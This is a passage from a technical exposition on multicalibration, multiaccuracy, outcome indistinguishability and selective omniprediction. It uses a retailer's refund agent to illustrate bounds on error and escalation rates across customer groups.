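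Raising the threshold does not help much. Even at t = 1, the bound for the non-English requests would be at least 10%, and ε / P(g and acted on) would grow because the agent would act on fewer of them. To lower the bound to 6%, the retailer needs an ε of 0.0003. That may be expensive, because the number of labelled examples needed can grow as fast as 1/ε³. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows this rate for lists of groups that get longer as ε shrinks.

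The true selective error will often be lower than the bound. It reaches the bound only if every request the agent handles in the group scores exactly t and all of ε is overconfidence at that score. If the 300 requests have an average score of 0.98, the first term is 2% instead of 5%, and the bound is 12%.

### Why calibration plus multiaccuracy is not enough

Multicalibration is harder to achieve than multiaccuracy, so a company might settle for calibrated multiaccuracy, which requires a score to be multiaccurate and also calibrated over all requests together. This does not protect individual groups at the threshold. Suppose the retailer's requests come in equal numbers through two channels, A and B. In each channel, half the requests score 0.95 and half score 0.60.

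| | Accuracy at score 0.95 | Accuracy at score 0.60 | Average accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Channel B | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

The bottom row shows that the score is perfectly calibrated, and the last two columns show that it is perfectly multiaccurate. At a threshold of 0.95, the agent acts alone on 2,500 requests from each channel. It gets none wrong in B and 250 wrong in A, a selective error of 10% in A. An error costs 100 and a review costs 5, so errors on these requests from A cost the retailer an average of 10 per request, and reviewing all 2,500 would save it 12,500 a month.

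Both checks miss the bias because each uses an average that hides it. Calibration averages over the channels, so B's perfect record at 0.95 offsets A's shortfall there. Multiaccuracy averages over the scores, so A's good results at 0.60 offset its bad results at 0.95. A multicalibrated score would treat each of the four combinations of channel and score separately, and would give A's requests 0.90 and 0.65 instead of 0.95 and 0.60.

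Selective error can be much higher in small groups. Suppose A makes up only 5% of requests, with an accuracy of 0.55 at a score of 0.95 and 1.00 at a score of 0.60. A's average accuracy is still 0.775. If accuracy in B is about 0.971 and 0.579 at the same two scores, the score is again perfectly calibrated and multiaccurate, and the selective error is still 5% over all requests but 45% in A.

### What calibrated multiaccuracy does secure

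The combination is still worth more than either of its parts, as Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, show. They use the score to make a yes-or-no forecast: the agent will be right if p(x) is at least 0.5, and wrong otherwise. They then compare this forecast with a class of simple rules c(x), which equal 1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong". One such rule might predict failure for all non-English requests over $1,000 and success for everything else. The quality of a rule is its correlation with the outcome,

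cor(y, c) = E[c(x) (2y − 1)],

which is the share of requests it calls correctly minus the share it calls wrongly.

A multiaccurate forecast can still be useless. In a version of their example, three fair coins are tossed, and y = 1 if at least two land heads. The class contains every rule based on the first two coins. The score is calculated the same way as y, but with heads and tails swapped on the third coin. If the first two coins agree, they settle the outcome and the score is right. If they differ, the third coin decides and the score is wrong. The score is multiaccurate because its average matches the average outcome for every result of the first two coins. But it is right only half the time, whether it is 1 or 0, so it contains no information about y. A prediction based on the first coin alone would be right 75% of the time.

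Calibration alone can be just as useless, because a constant score can satisfy it, but each condition repairs the other's weakness. Suppose the score is calibrated to within τ and multiaccurate over the rules to within τ. Calibration means that scores far from 0.5 must be informative, so that

cor(y, forecast) ≥ 2E|p(x) − 0.5| − 2τ.

Multiaccuracy means that if some rule c predicts well, the scores cannot all stay close to 0.5:

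2E|p(x) − 0.5| ≥ cor(y, c) − 2τ.

Together they give cor(y, forecast) ≥ cor(y, c) − 4τ for every rule c in the class. The forecast's accuracy is therefore at most 2τ below the best rule's, which is one percentage point if τ = 0.005.

This guarantee is valid but doesn't answer the retailer's question. A cutoff of 0.5 is right when an error costs twice as much as a review, and the retailer's errors cost twenty times as much. The guarantee also covers accuracy over all requests, not within each group. In the example with channels A and B, every score is above 0.5 and the agent is right more often than not in all four cells, so no rule based on the channel beats the forecast, even with a selective error of 10% in A. Calibration still keeps the overall selective error at 5%, and multiaccuracy lets the retailer predict how many errors to expect if the agent handles a whole channel alone.

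Calibrated multiaccuracy is easier to achieve than multicalibration because, as Casacuberta and colleagues point out, a company can do it with standard regression and calibration software. It also requires fewer calls to a weak agnostic learner. In their comparison, if τ is the tolerance and β is the correlation the learner achieves, the number of calls grows as 1/β² for calibrated multiaccuracy, the same as for multiaccuracy alone, and as 1/(τ²β⁴) for multicalibration. Halving both τ and β therefore multiplies the number of calls by 4 for calibrated multiaccuracy and by 64 for multicalibration.

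### Asking for less than full multicalibration

There are useful conditions between the two extremes. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, put them all into one formula by giving each request a weight w that depends on its score:

|E[g(x) w(p(x)) (y − p(x))]| ≤ ε for every g on the list and every w in a chosen set.

This is multiaccuracy if the only weight is w = 1, and a form of multicalibration if each weight picks out one narrow interval of scores. Gopalan and colleagues mainly study the cases in between, particularly adding the weight w(p) = p to multiaccuracy. They prove that the average of p(x)² in each group then exceeds the average of the squared true probabilities by at most a small error. In this sense the scores can't be overconfident, because they can't be more spread out than the true probabilities.

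This rules out the example with two channels. In A, the average squared score is 0.631 and the average squared true probability is 0.616. But it does not guarantee the error rate above a threshold in general. Suppose a third of a group's requests score 0.95, a third 0.775 and a third 0.60, with accuracies of 0.90, 0.875 and 0.55. The biases average to zero, both unweighted and weighted by score, but the selective error at a threshold of 0.95 is 10%, twice the 5% that the score implies.

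For an escalation rule, a better weight equals 1 when p(x) ≥ t and 0 otherwise. The condition then limits the agent's overconfidence on exactly those requests in each group that it handles alone. The derivation of the selective-error bound used only this limit, so the same bound follows from one condition per group instead of one for every group and confidence level. The repair is also simpler. Whenever a group violates the condition, the algorithm shifts the scores of all the requests in that group that the agent would handle alone. By the squared-error argument, each shift lowers the squared error by more than ε², so there are at most 1/ε² shifts. However, the guarantee covers only the threshold the retailer chose in advance. If the cost of a review rises from 5 to 10, the best threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.90, and the retailer has to repair the score again.

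## Outcome indistinguishability and decisions with changing costs

The retailer's costs will change, and the best threshold will change with them. For example, reviews may cost more in December, when staff work overtime, and less in a quiet month. A score repaired for a single threshold would need a new repair each time, so the retailer would prefer one score that forecasts costs correctly at every threshold and in every group. Outcome indistinguishability is a general way to state such requirements. It requires that no test on a chosen list can distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes simulated using the score.

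### Real and simulated outcomes

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) starts from an old puzzle about what a probability means for an event that happens only once, such as one patient's survival. A refund request with its own wording and order history also happens only once. The agent's action on it is either right or wrong, and nobody observes a probability of 0.95. But the retailer can check whether outcomes generated from its scores, taken together, would look like the real ones.

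To simulate an outcome for request x, the retailer draws ỹ = 1 with probability p(x) and ỹ = 0 otherwise. A test A takes a request and an outcome and returns 1 or 0. The score is outcome indistinguishable for a list of tests, within an error ε, if

|Pr(A(x, y) = 1) − Pr(A(x, ỹ) = 1)| ≤ ε for every test A on the list.

The left-hand side is the test's advantage. It matters only whether the test returns 1 equally often with simulated and real outcomes, and returning 1 is neither good nor bad. For example, a test might return 1 if the request is not in English and the action was correct. Suppose again that 5% of requests are not in English, and that the agent's average confidence on them is 0.93 but it gets 81% of them right. With simulated outcomes, the test returns 1 for 4.65% of all requests (5% × 0.93). With real outcomes, it returns 1 for 4.05% (5% × 0.81), so its advantage is 0.006.

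### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with outcomes and has to tell whether the outcomes are real or simulated. This gets easier as the board learns more about the program, so the definition has four versions, which differ in how much the board knows.

| Access | What the auditor receives besides the request and its outcome | Example of a test | Size of a score that passes |
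|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Not in English, and correct | s/ε² |
| Sample | The score for that request | Not in English, scored 0.95, and correct | s/ε² |
| Query | Scores for any other requests the auditor asks about | Correct, and the score would fall if the message were in English | s × q^(1/ε²) |
| Code | The program that computes the score | Any of the above, or an analysis of the program | d^(2^(1/ε²)) |

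In the last column, s is the size of the largest test, q is the number of queries a test can make and d is the number of bits that describe a request. The formulas leave out constant factors, including those in the exponents.

With no access, outcome indistinguishability is essentially multiaccuracy. The test "in group g, and correct" has an advantage of |E[g(x) (y − p(x))]|, which is the multiaccuracy error for g. In the other direction, the advantage of any test A equals

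|E[(A(x, 1) − A(x, 0)) (y − p(x))]|.

The requests with A(x, 1) = 1 form one group and those with A(x, 0) = 1 form another. If both groups are on the retailer's list and the score is multiaccurate within ε, the test's advantage is at most 2ε.

Sample access corresponds to multicalibration in the same way. In the earlier example, the agent gets 81% of the non-English requests right, but half of the non-English requests score 1.00 and half score 0.62. A test that doesn't use the score can't distinguish simulated outcomes from real ones here. The test "not in English, scored 1.00, and correct" returns 1 for 2.5% of all requests with simulated outcomes and about 2.03% with real ones. Each cell of the multicalibration error has a test like this, and the test's advantage is the bias in that cell.

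The correspondence is tight in principle, but protecting small cells requires a very small error. Suppose the retailer has 20 score levels and groups that each make up at least 5% of requests, and wants every cell with at least 0.25% of its group's requests to be accurate within 0.05. The smallest such cell contains 0.0125% of all requests, so Dwork and colleagues' conversion needs an advantage of at most about 6 in a million. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that a single deterministic score can pass any finite list of sample-access tests with close to the smallest error possible for the amount of data.

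Query access adds tests that compare a request's score with the scores of related requests. These tests in effect use groups that depend on the score itself, so the groups change whenever the retailer repairs the score. The extra power comes from choosing queries after seeing the request. If the auditor makes all its queries beforehand and keeps only a short summary of the answers, a longer list of sample-access tests can replace its tests, with one copy of each test for every possible summary.

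### What the stronger levels cost

Dwork and colleagues extend the repair procedure for multicalibration to build a score at every level, using tests in place of cells. Whenever a test has an advantage above ε, the procedure shifts the scores to reduce it. Each shift lowers the average squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities by at least 3ε²/4, so the procedure stops after at most 4/(3ε²) rounds, or 133 for ε = 0.1.

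Without queries, each round adds one more test to the program that computes the score, so the program grows slowly. If each test makes q queries, the added test has to run the current program q times, so the new program contains about q copies of the old one. With two queries per test, 133 rounds could enlarge the program by a factor of about 10⁴⁰. Growth is even worse when tests can access the program's code, because the tests themselves have to grow with the program they examine. None of these bounds on program size depends on how complicated the real process behind the outcomes is.

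A cleverer procedure probably can't avoid the growth in general. Dwork and colleagues show this using the problem of counting cliques, sets of k points in a network that are all linked to one another. Computer scientists believe that the time needed to count them grows as the number of points in the network raised to a power proportional to k. Dwork and colleagues construct a population in which the outcomes are answers to a series of increasingly hard counting problems. A test can check an answer quickly by querying the score for answers to the next easier problem. A score that passes all the tests must therefore give correct answers to the hardest problem, even though each test is fast.

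Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores used in American courts should at least be able to query the program, not just see its past predictions. With the same computing budget, an auditor who can make queries can run much stronger tests. A retailer that rents its confidence score from a vendor could ask for query access for the same reason. Sample access is enough for the escalation rule itself, because the rule uses only the request and its score.

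### Treating an escalation rule as a test

Let ℓ(y, a) be the cost of action a when the outcome is y. For the retailer, acting alone costs ℓ(1, act) = 0 or ℓ(0, act) = 100, and escalating costs 5 in both cases. An escalation rule chooses an action a(x) from the request and its score. Because y is either 0 or 1,

ℓ(y, a) = ℓ(0, a) + y × (ℓ(1, a) − ℓ(0, a)).

The retailer can forecast the cost before it knows any outcomes by putting p(x) in place of y. When it subtracts the forecast from the true cost, ℓ(0, a) cancels, which leaves for each group g

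true cost − forecast cost = E[g(x) (y − p(x)) (ℓ(1, a(x)) − ℓ(0, a(x)))].

The last bracket is −100 if the agent acts and 0 if it escalates, so

true cost − forecast cost = 100 × E[g(x) 1{agent acts} (p(x) − y)].

The right-hand side is, up to sign and a factor of 100, the advantage of the test "in group g, the agent acts, and the action is correct". If the score passes this test within ε, the forecast is wrong by at most 100ε per incoming request, or 100ε/P(g) per request in the group.

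Suppose the agent acts on 300 of the 500 non-English requests, with an average score of 0.98, and escalates the other 200. The forecast cost is 1,600 a month, from 6 errors at 100 each and 200 reviews at 5 each. With ε = 0.0003, which is 3 requests in 10,000, the true cost is between 1,300 and 1,900. With ε = 0.003, it could be as high as 4,600.

The same argument works for rules that treat groups differently, such as a threshold of 0.99 for orders over $1,000 and 0.95 for the rest. Costs can also vary between requests, for example when a wrong decision on a larger order costs more, but the tests then have to weight each request by its cost. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) covers such cost functions. If the score is multicalibrated within ε, the bound of 100ε holds for every group and every threshold at once, so the retailer can change its threshold without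 repairing the score.

Forecasts are useful because outcomes often become known late or not at all. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital that can't follow up on all its patients. Similarly, a customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses might never complain.

### One score for many cost functions

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) explains the value of a single forecast with an example. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 0.1, and having none on a rainy day costs 0.9, so carrying one is best whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone planning a party or turning off the sprinklers has different costs and needs a different cutoff, but can use the same forecast.

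If the forecast is calibrated, each of these people can treat it as the true probability and do at least as well as with any other rule based on the forecast alone. They also know their average cost in advance. Zhao and colleagues call these two guarantees decision calibration. In one of their examples, a decision-maker incurs a cost of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and β for "I don't know". This is an escalation rule with β as the cost of review (0.05 for the retailer). They prove that forecasts are decision calibrated for every β between 0 and 1 exactly when the confidence score is calibrated. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves a similar equivalence for yes-or-no outcomes when the two kinds of mistake have different costs.

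A constant score can be calibrated, though, so none of this means that the decisions are good. Omniprediction adds a comparison with other rules. Let C be a set of rival rules, such as "escalate every non-English request over $1,000 and act on the rest". For a cost function ℓ, let k(p) be the action with the lowest expected cost if p is the true probability. For the retailer, that just means comparing p with the threshold. The score is an omnipredictor if

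E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε for every rival c in C and every cost function ℓ in a chosen set.

The rivals have an advantage here because the best rival can be different for each cost function, while the score has to stay the same and only the simple adjustment k changes.

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, derive omniprediction from two conditions. Decision outcome indistinguishability requires the forecast cost of the score's own rule to be within ε₁ of its true cost. Hypothesis outcome indistinguishability requires the same of every rival, within ε₂. The proof has three steps:

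1. The true cost of the score's rule is at most its forecast cost plus ε₁.
2. The forecast cost of the score's rule is no higher than that of any rival. When the score itself generates the outcomes, p(x) is the true probability, so k(p(x)) is the best possible action.
3. A rival's forecast cost is at most its true cost plus ε₂.

The score's rule therefore has a loss at most ε₁ + ε₂ higher than any rival's. Loss outcome indistinguishability combines the two conditions by requiring the difference in loss between each rival and the score's rule to be nearly the same for real and simulated outcomes. This condition alone is enough for omniprediction.

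Calibration gives the first condition, and multiaccuracy gives the second, provided the list of groups includes, for each rival, the set of requests on which it would act. Calibrated multiaccuracy is therefore enough to make a predictor an omnipredictor. In preliminary experiments with several common cost functions, the predictor that Gopalan and colleagues built this way always matched or beat the best linear predictor fitted to each cost function separately.

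Multicalibration does not always imply loss outcome indistinguishability. Gopalan and colleagues construct a perfectly multicalibrated score that fails when the cost is the fourth power of the prediction error. This can happen only when rivals can output more than two values, because the cost function can then turn a rival's output into a pattern that is not on the list. An escalation rule has only two actions, so the problem doesn't arise.

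These guarantees average over all requests, so they can hide differences between channels. In the two-channel example, the score is calibrated and multiaccurate, but at a score of 0.95 the agent gets 90% of requests right in channel A and all of them right in channel B. With a threshold of 0.95, the monthly costs are as follows.

| | Forecast cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 25,000 | 37,500 |
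| Channel B | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| Both | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The total is exactly right, and no rule based on the channel alone costs less than 50,000. But a test that uses both the channel and the score reveals the error in each channel. The retailer needs multicalibration to forecast costs correctly for every group and every threshold.

### Whether omniprediction needs multigroup conditions

Most known ways to build an omnipredictor rely on multicalibration or calibrated multiaccuracy. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, October 2026) shows that omniprediction requires neither, and that an omnipredictor's average score need not even match the average outcome. Loss outcome indistinguishability, however, does require a form of calibrated multiaccuracy.

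The proof for omniprediction starts from the fact that moving any of an omnipredictor's scores closer to the true probability, without overshooting, gives another omnipredictor. With an escalation rule, for example, the move changes the action only if it crosses the threshold. In that case the true probability is on the new side of the threshold too, so the new action is better.

The retailer could therefore correct only the scores that are too low. The decisions can only improve, but the average score may be badly wrong. In a version of the paper's example, each request has ten independent features, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the agent succeeds exactly when an odd number of them are yes. Each rival rule uses a single feature, and no single feature helps predict success, so a score of 0.5 for every request is an omnipredictor. Raising the score to 1 for the requests the agent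 gets right gives another omnipredictor, with an average score of 0.75, although the agent is right only half the time.

With a threshold of 0.95, this score leads to perfect decisions, because the agent acts on exactly the requests it will get right. But if the retailer used the score to estimate how many errors the agent would make on all 10,000 requests, it would expect 2,500 when the actual number is 5,000. An omnipredictor can therefore lead to good decisions without supporting any guarantee about error rates.

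Loss outcome indistinguishability rules this out if some action is neutral, meaning it costs the same whatever the outcome. Escalating at a fixed cost of 5 is neutral. Suppose "escalate everything" is one of the rivals. Its forecast cost is always exactly right, so any error in the forecast difference between its cost and that of the score's rule must come from the forecast for the score's rule. If the score satisfies loss outcome indistinguishability within ε, that forecast is therefore correct within ε. Comparing the score's rule with each of the other rivals then shows that their forecasts are correct within 2ε. For a single cost function, this requires calibration only on average above the threshold, not at every confidence level.

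An earlier result concerns a stronger version, swap omniprediction, in which the rival rule and the cost function can change with the score level. This version does require multicalibration, essentially because it allows rivals such as "escalate requests from channel A that score 0.95".

Casacuberta and colleagues suggest that methods designed to achieve loss outcome indistinguishability may do more than omniprediction requires. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) found that calibrated multiaccuracy can require more labelled data than omniprediction, but Casacuberta and colleagues point out that this result depends on the usual strict measure of calibration, which checks it separately at each predicted value.

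### Why the score need not be the true probability

A score can pass every test on a long list and still be far from the true probability for a particular request. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which half the outcomes are certain to be 1 and half are certain to be 0, but no efficient test can tell the two halves apart. A score of 0.5 for everyone passes all such tests but is wrong by 0.5 for every individual. They describe their result as having a drawback as well as a benefit, since it shows that one can learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient test can detect.

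Two calibrated scores can also disagree about the same request. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecaster might give a 60% chance of rain for a day and another 30%, because each forecast is an average over a different set of days. Suppose the retailer has two calibrated scores. One uses only language and gives a $1,400 request in Portuguese 0.81, the success rate for non-English requests. The other uses only the amount and gives the same request 0.96, the success rate for orders over $1,000. With a threshold of 0.95, the request goes to staff under the first score, and the agent acts under the second. Putting both groups on the list removes the bias in each, but it doesn't determine the probability for this one customer.

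Dwork and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, in which a test receives the real outcome along with either the true probability or the score. When almost every outcome is practically certain either way, the score must be close to the true probability to pass even one simple test of this kind. This makes the definition too strict to be useful, because if the outcomes follow no pattern, the only way to pass is to have already observed nearly all of them.

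New information can reveal differences that the old tests missed. Suppose the retailer starts asking customers for photos of damaged goods. Among requests that score 0.95, the agent might be right every time for the three-quarters with a clear photo and 80% of the time for the rest. The retailer can add tests that use the photos and continue the repair from its current score. The number of large corrections is still limited, however many kinds of information the retailer adds.

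## Escalation rules built from a multigroup predictor

Once the retailer has a score that is reliable in every group, it still needs a rule for turning that score into actions. The rules so far choose between acting on the agent's proposal and escalating it. *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, 2025) studies rules that can predict yes, predict no or abstain. It proves one guarantee about the total loss of such a rule and another about how often the rule abstains in each group.

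In the refund example, suppose every refund is either due or not due, and let q(x) be the estimated probability that it is due. Predicting yes means paying, predicting no means refusing, and abstaining means escalating. The agent's confidence score p(x) is q(x) if it pays and 1 − q(x) if it refuses.

### Separate prices for each kind of mistake

In Chow's model, abstaining has a fixed price. The generalised Chow loss also puts separate prices on false positives (paying a refund that is not due) and false negatives (refusing one that is due):

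expected loss = E[λ ℓ₊ + μ ℓ₋ + ν ℓ?]

Here ℓ₊ is the loss from a prediction when the true answer is no, ℓ₋ is the loss from a prediction when it is yes, and ℓ? is the loss from abstaining. λ, μ and ν weight these losses, and only the term that applies to a request counts.

Suppose a wrong payment costs the retailer 100, a wrong refusal costs 50 (because some customers complain and get their money after all) and a review costs 5. The expected costs are 100 × (1 − q) for paying, 50 × q for refusing and 5 for escalating. The agent should pay if q is at least 0.95, refuse if q is at most 0.10 and escalate in between. If a review costs 10, the agent should escalate only when q is between 0.20 and 0.90.

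In Casacuberta and Kanade's simplest example, either mistake has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.1. Predicting the more likely answer has an expected loss of q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. The rule abstains when q is between 0.1 and 0.9, because this expected loss is then greater than 0.1. This is equivalent to applying the earlier loss-based rule to the confidence score with a threshold of 0.9.

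The loss from escalating can also depend on the true answer, for instance because waiting is worse for a customer who is owed money. If that loss is 0.3 when the answer is yes and 0.1 when it is no, the agent escalates when q is between 0.125 and 0.75. At q = 0.8, the average loss is 0.26 from escalating and 0.20 from paying, so the agent pays.

Whatever the prices, the agent escalates on at most one interval of q. The expected cost of any fixed action is a straight line in q, and so is the cost of escalating. The cost of the best unreviewed action is the lowest of the fixed-action lines at each q, which makes it a concave curve. A straight line can lie below a concave curve on at most one interval. With the retailer's prices, the curve peaks at 33.3 when q = 2/3, so the agent should never escalate if a review costs more than that.

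The ends of the interval depend only on the prices, so the retailer can recalculate the interval without new data. Escalating at random doesn't help, because the expected cost of a random choice lies between the expected costs of the two options.

### One score for many prices

This rule would be optimal if q(x) were the true probability. Casacuberta and Kanade show that a multicalibrated score is nearly as good. They extend omniprediction to rules that can abstain, calling a score a selective omnipredictor if, for every set of prices in a chosen family, using it in the rule above costs at most slightly more than using any rival rule. A rival rule takes the output of a function in a class C, such as a decision tree that asks up to three yes-or-no questions about a request, and can use that output in any way to decide whether to pay, refuse or escalate.

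The proof divides the requests into cells in which the score has one value v and the rival's tree has one output. Within a cell, each rule takes a single action. Let φ be the fraction of refunds in the cell that are due. If φ = v, the score's rule takes the cheapest action, so the rival can't do better. If φ differs from v, the size of the difference limits the rival's advantage. Suppose v = 0.96 but φ = 0.94. The agent pays the refund at an expected cost of 6, while escalating costs 5, so a rival that escalates saves 1 per request.

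Multicalibration keeps the average difference between φ and v below ε. If no single cost exceeds β, the total disadvantage is at most 4βε per request, plus a small rounding term when the rivals' outputs are continuous. For the retailer, β is 100, so with ε = 0.003 the bound is 1.2 per request, or 12,000 a month, compared with 50,000 for reviewing everything. The same bound holds for any set of prices up to 100.

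Inside a group, the bound has to be divided by the group's share, even if the score is multicalibrated over every combination of rival and group. For the non-English requests it becomes 24 per request, which is useless because escalating all of them would cost only 5 each. (*Panprediction* (2025) extends ordinary omniprediction to losses measured within overlapping groups.)

Casacuberta and Kanade leave open whether calibrated multiaccuracy would be enough for this cost guarantee. It is enough for a fixed list of rival rules, by the same argument as for ordinary omniprediction. The list of groups must include, for each rival rule, the set of requests it pays and the set it refuses.

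### A test on synthetic data

Casacuberta and Kanade tested the method on 10,000 synthetic examples with 20 features each. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to produce the initial scores. They then multicalibrated the scores on 2,000 examples, using trees of depth 3 as the class C, and measured the results on another 2,000. For comparison, they trained a separate depth-3 tree, with an option to abstain, for each set of penalties. In the table, either kind of mistake has a penalty of 1.

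| Price of abstaining | Interval of abstention | Single score: autonomous share | Single score: selective error | Single score: total loss | Separate tree: autonomous share | Separate tree: total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 22.0% | 4.5% | 0.088 | 2.3% | 0.098 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 52.7% | 8.3% | 0.139 | 3.8% | 0.194 |
| 0.3 if yes, 0.1 if no | 0.125 to 0.75 | 42.9% | 5.8% | 0.144 | 2.5% | 0.198 |

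The single score had a lower loss than the trees at all three sets of penalties, and again in three repeats with new synthetic data. But the trees were a weak baseline. In the repeats, when the penalty for abstaining was 0.1, their reported losses were between 0.108 and 0.122, higher than the 0.1 loss from abstaining on everything.

Part of this seems to come from how the paper calculates the trees' losses. Before adding the loss from abstaining, it apparently multiplies the error rate among accepted cases by the share accepted for the single score but not for the trees. With that scaling applied to both and a penalty of 0.1 per abstention, the trees' losses range from 0.092 to 0.098 over the four runs, and the single score's from 0.062 to 0.088. The single score's losses are still lower, but it started from a random forest, a much stronger model than one small tree. Without a test of the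 forest's original scores under the same rule, it is unclear how much multicalibration contributed.

### Limiting escalation in every group

A rule with a low total cost can still send almost all of a small group's requests to staff, so that these customers wait while others get an immediate answer. Casacuberta and Kanade's second guarantee, multigroup selective classification, addresses this with two conditions:

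Pr(the agent acts alone and is wrong) ≤ ε,

For every listed group g and every error-free rule r, Pr(x is in g and the agent escalates) ≤ Pr(x is in g and r escalates) + ε.

The first line limits the unreviewed-error rate, and the second limits the share of requests that the agent escalates in each group. An error-free rule r combines two functions from the class C. One picks out requests for which a refund is always due, which the rule pays, and the other picks out requests for which a refund is never due, which the rule refuses. The rule escalates everything else. The best such rule can differ between groups, but the agent has to compete with all of them using a single rule.

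Suppose an error-free rule handles 300 of the 500 non-English requests, perhaps by paying whenever the carrier has confirmed a return, and escalates the other 200. With ε = 0.01, which is 100 requests a month, the agent escalates at most 100 more than this rule does, for a total of 300. It therefore handles at least 40% of the group alone, compared with the rule's 60%.

If "all requests" is the only group, this is fully reliable learning. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (Kanade and Thaler, 2014) traces the idea to earlier work by Kalai, Kanade and Mansour. A selective omnipredictor can achieve fully reliable learning if the retailer sets the loss for a review to ε/2 times the loss for an error. For ε = 0.01, the agent then acts without review only when its confidence is at least 0.995.

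### Why calibrated multiaccuracy is enough

The guarantee for groups needs only calibrated multiaccuracy. The score must be calibrated over all requests and multiaccurate for every combination of a function in C and a listed group, both within ε²/8. The agent pays if q(x) ≥ 1 − ε, refuses if q(x) ≤ ε, and escalates otherwise.

Take any group g and any error-free rule r. The proof, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

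1. Let A be the set of requests in g that r would pay. All of these refunds are due, so y = 1 throughout A.
2. Multiaccuracy on A therefore means that E[1{x in A} (1 − q(x))] ≤ ε²/8.
3. Every request in A that the agent does not pay has 1 − q(x) > ε. Such requests can make up at most (ε²/8)/ε = ε/8 of all requests, because otherwise the average in step 2 would be too large.
4. The same argument applies to the requests that r would refuse. The agent therefore escalates at most ε/4 of all requests that are in g and that r would have handled, which is well within the permitted ε.

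Because the predictor is calibrated, at least a fraction 1 − ε of the refunds the agent pays are due, and at least the same fraction of its refusals are correct, apart from the small calibration error.

Multiaccuracy thus limits escalation in each group, while calibration limits errors overall. But the required precision is high. For ε = 0.01, ε²/8 is 1 in 80,000, or one request in eight months at 10,000 requests a month.

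### Rivals that never make a mistake

The comparison with error-free rules can be easy to pass, because it excludes any rule that would wrongly pay even one refund in a million. Real tasks often have some unpredictable errors everywhere, for example because of fraud or mistakes in the records. The only error-free rule may then be to escalate everything, and an agent that escalates everything meets both conditions.

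The construction in the proof tolerates somewhat more error by a rival than the definition does. If the rival makes wrong payments on a share η of all requests, the bound in step 2 becomes ε²/8 + η, which adds η/ε to the share that the agent may escalate. With ε = 0.01, one wrong payment every ten months lets the agent escalate only 10 extra requests a month. Ten wrong payments a month raise that to 1,000, twice the number of non-English requests, so the guarantee no longer limits escalation in that group.

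*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) compares a learner with the best rule in a class, even if that rule makes mistakes. Cases arrive one at a time, and an adversary can insert some of its own. Over T cases, the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond the best rule's and the number of ordinary cases on which it abstains both grow roughly as T^(2/3). For 10,000 cases, that is about 464, before factors that depend on the class. The guarantee does not cover separate groups.

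### Learning the rule

To build the score, the retailer needs a weak agnostic learner for combinations of functions and groups. The learner must detect, for example, that the score is too high for non-English requests that a particular tree would pay. Kanade (2026), in *Agnostic Learning, Multicalibration, and Omniprediction*, explains that the obstacle is usually computing time rather than data. For rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a cutoff, a modest sample is enough, but finding the weights that give the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, meaning no fast method is known for all cases. It is also unknown whether separate learners for C and for the groups would be enough.

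If the list of groups is short, the retailer can use a reliable learner instead. It runs the learner once per group, with the error limit divided by the number of groups, and combines the resulting rules by a vote. With ten groups and ε = 0.01, each rule can make errors on at most 0.1% of requests. For Casacuberta and Kanade's guarantee to hold, the vote should ignore rules that escalate. Otherwise, a request that the rule for large orders would pay could go to staff because the rules for two other groups escalate it, and the guarantee would no longer hold for large orders.

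Reliable learning may be easier than agnostic learning. For majority votes over n yes-or-no features, Kanade and Thaler's reliable learner has a running time that grows roughly as 2^√n, while that of known agnostic learners grows roughly as 2^n. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) lists practical shortcuts, such as giving extra weight to examples where a mistake would be serious, or predicting yes only where an ordinary classifier is most confident.

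These results assume a yes-or-no outcome. If the agent can also offer partial refunds, the retailer must again ask whether the proposed action is correct. A confident "no" then leaves the customer without an answer, so those requests also go to staff, and only the upper threshold remains. The part of the proof about payments still shows that, in every group, the agent acts alone on nearly as many requests as any rule in C that lets it act only when it is right.

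### Errors in small groups

The limit on errors applies to all requests together. For each group g, Casacuberta and Kanade prove only the error bound that any overall limit ε implies, which is ε/P(g). At ε = 0.01, this bound is 20% for the non-English requests. The conditions on groups therefore add a guarantee about escalation but none about errors.

As in the two-channel example, an exactly calibrated and multiaccurate score can hide a high error rate in one group, and the resulting rule can still meet both conditions of multigroup selective classification. Suppose ε = 0.02 and the month's requests look like this:

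| | Requests with q = 0.98 | Refunds due among them | Requests with q = 0.60 | Refunds due among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-English | 250 | 200 | 250 | 195 |
| English | 2,250 | 2,250 | 7,250 | 4,305 |
| All | 2,500 | 2,450 | 7,500 | 4,500 |

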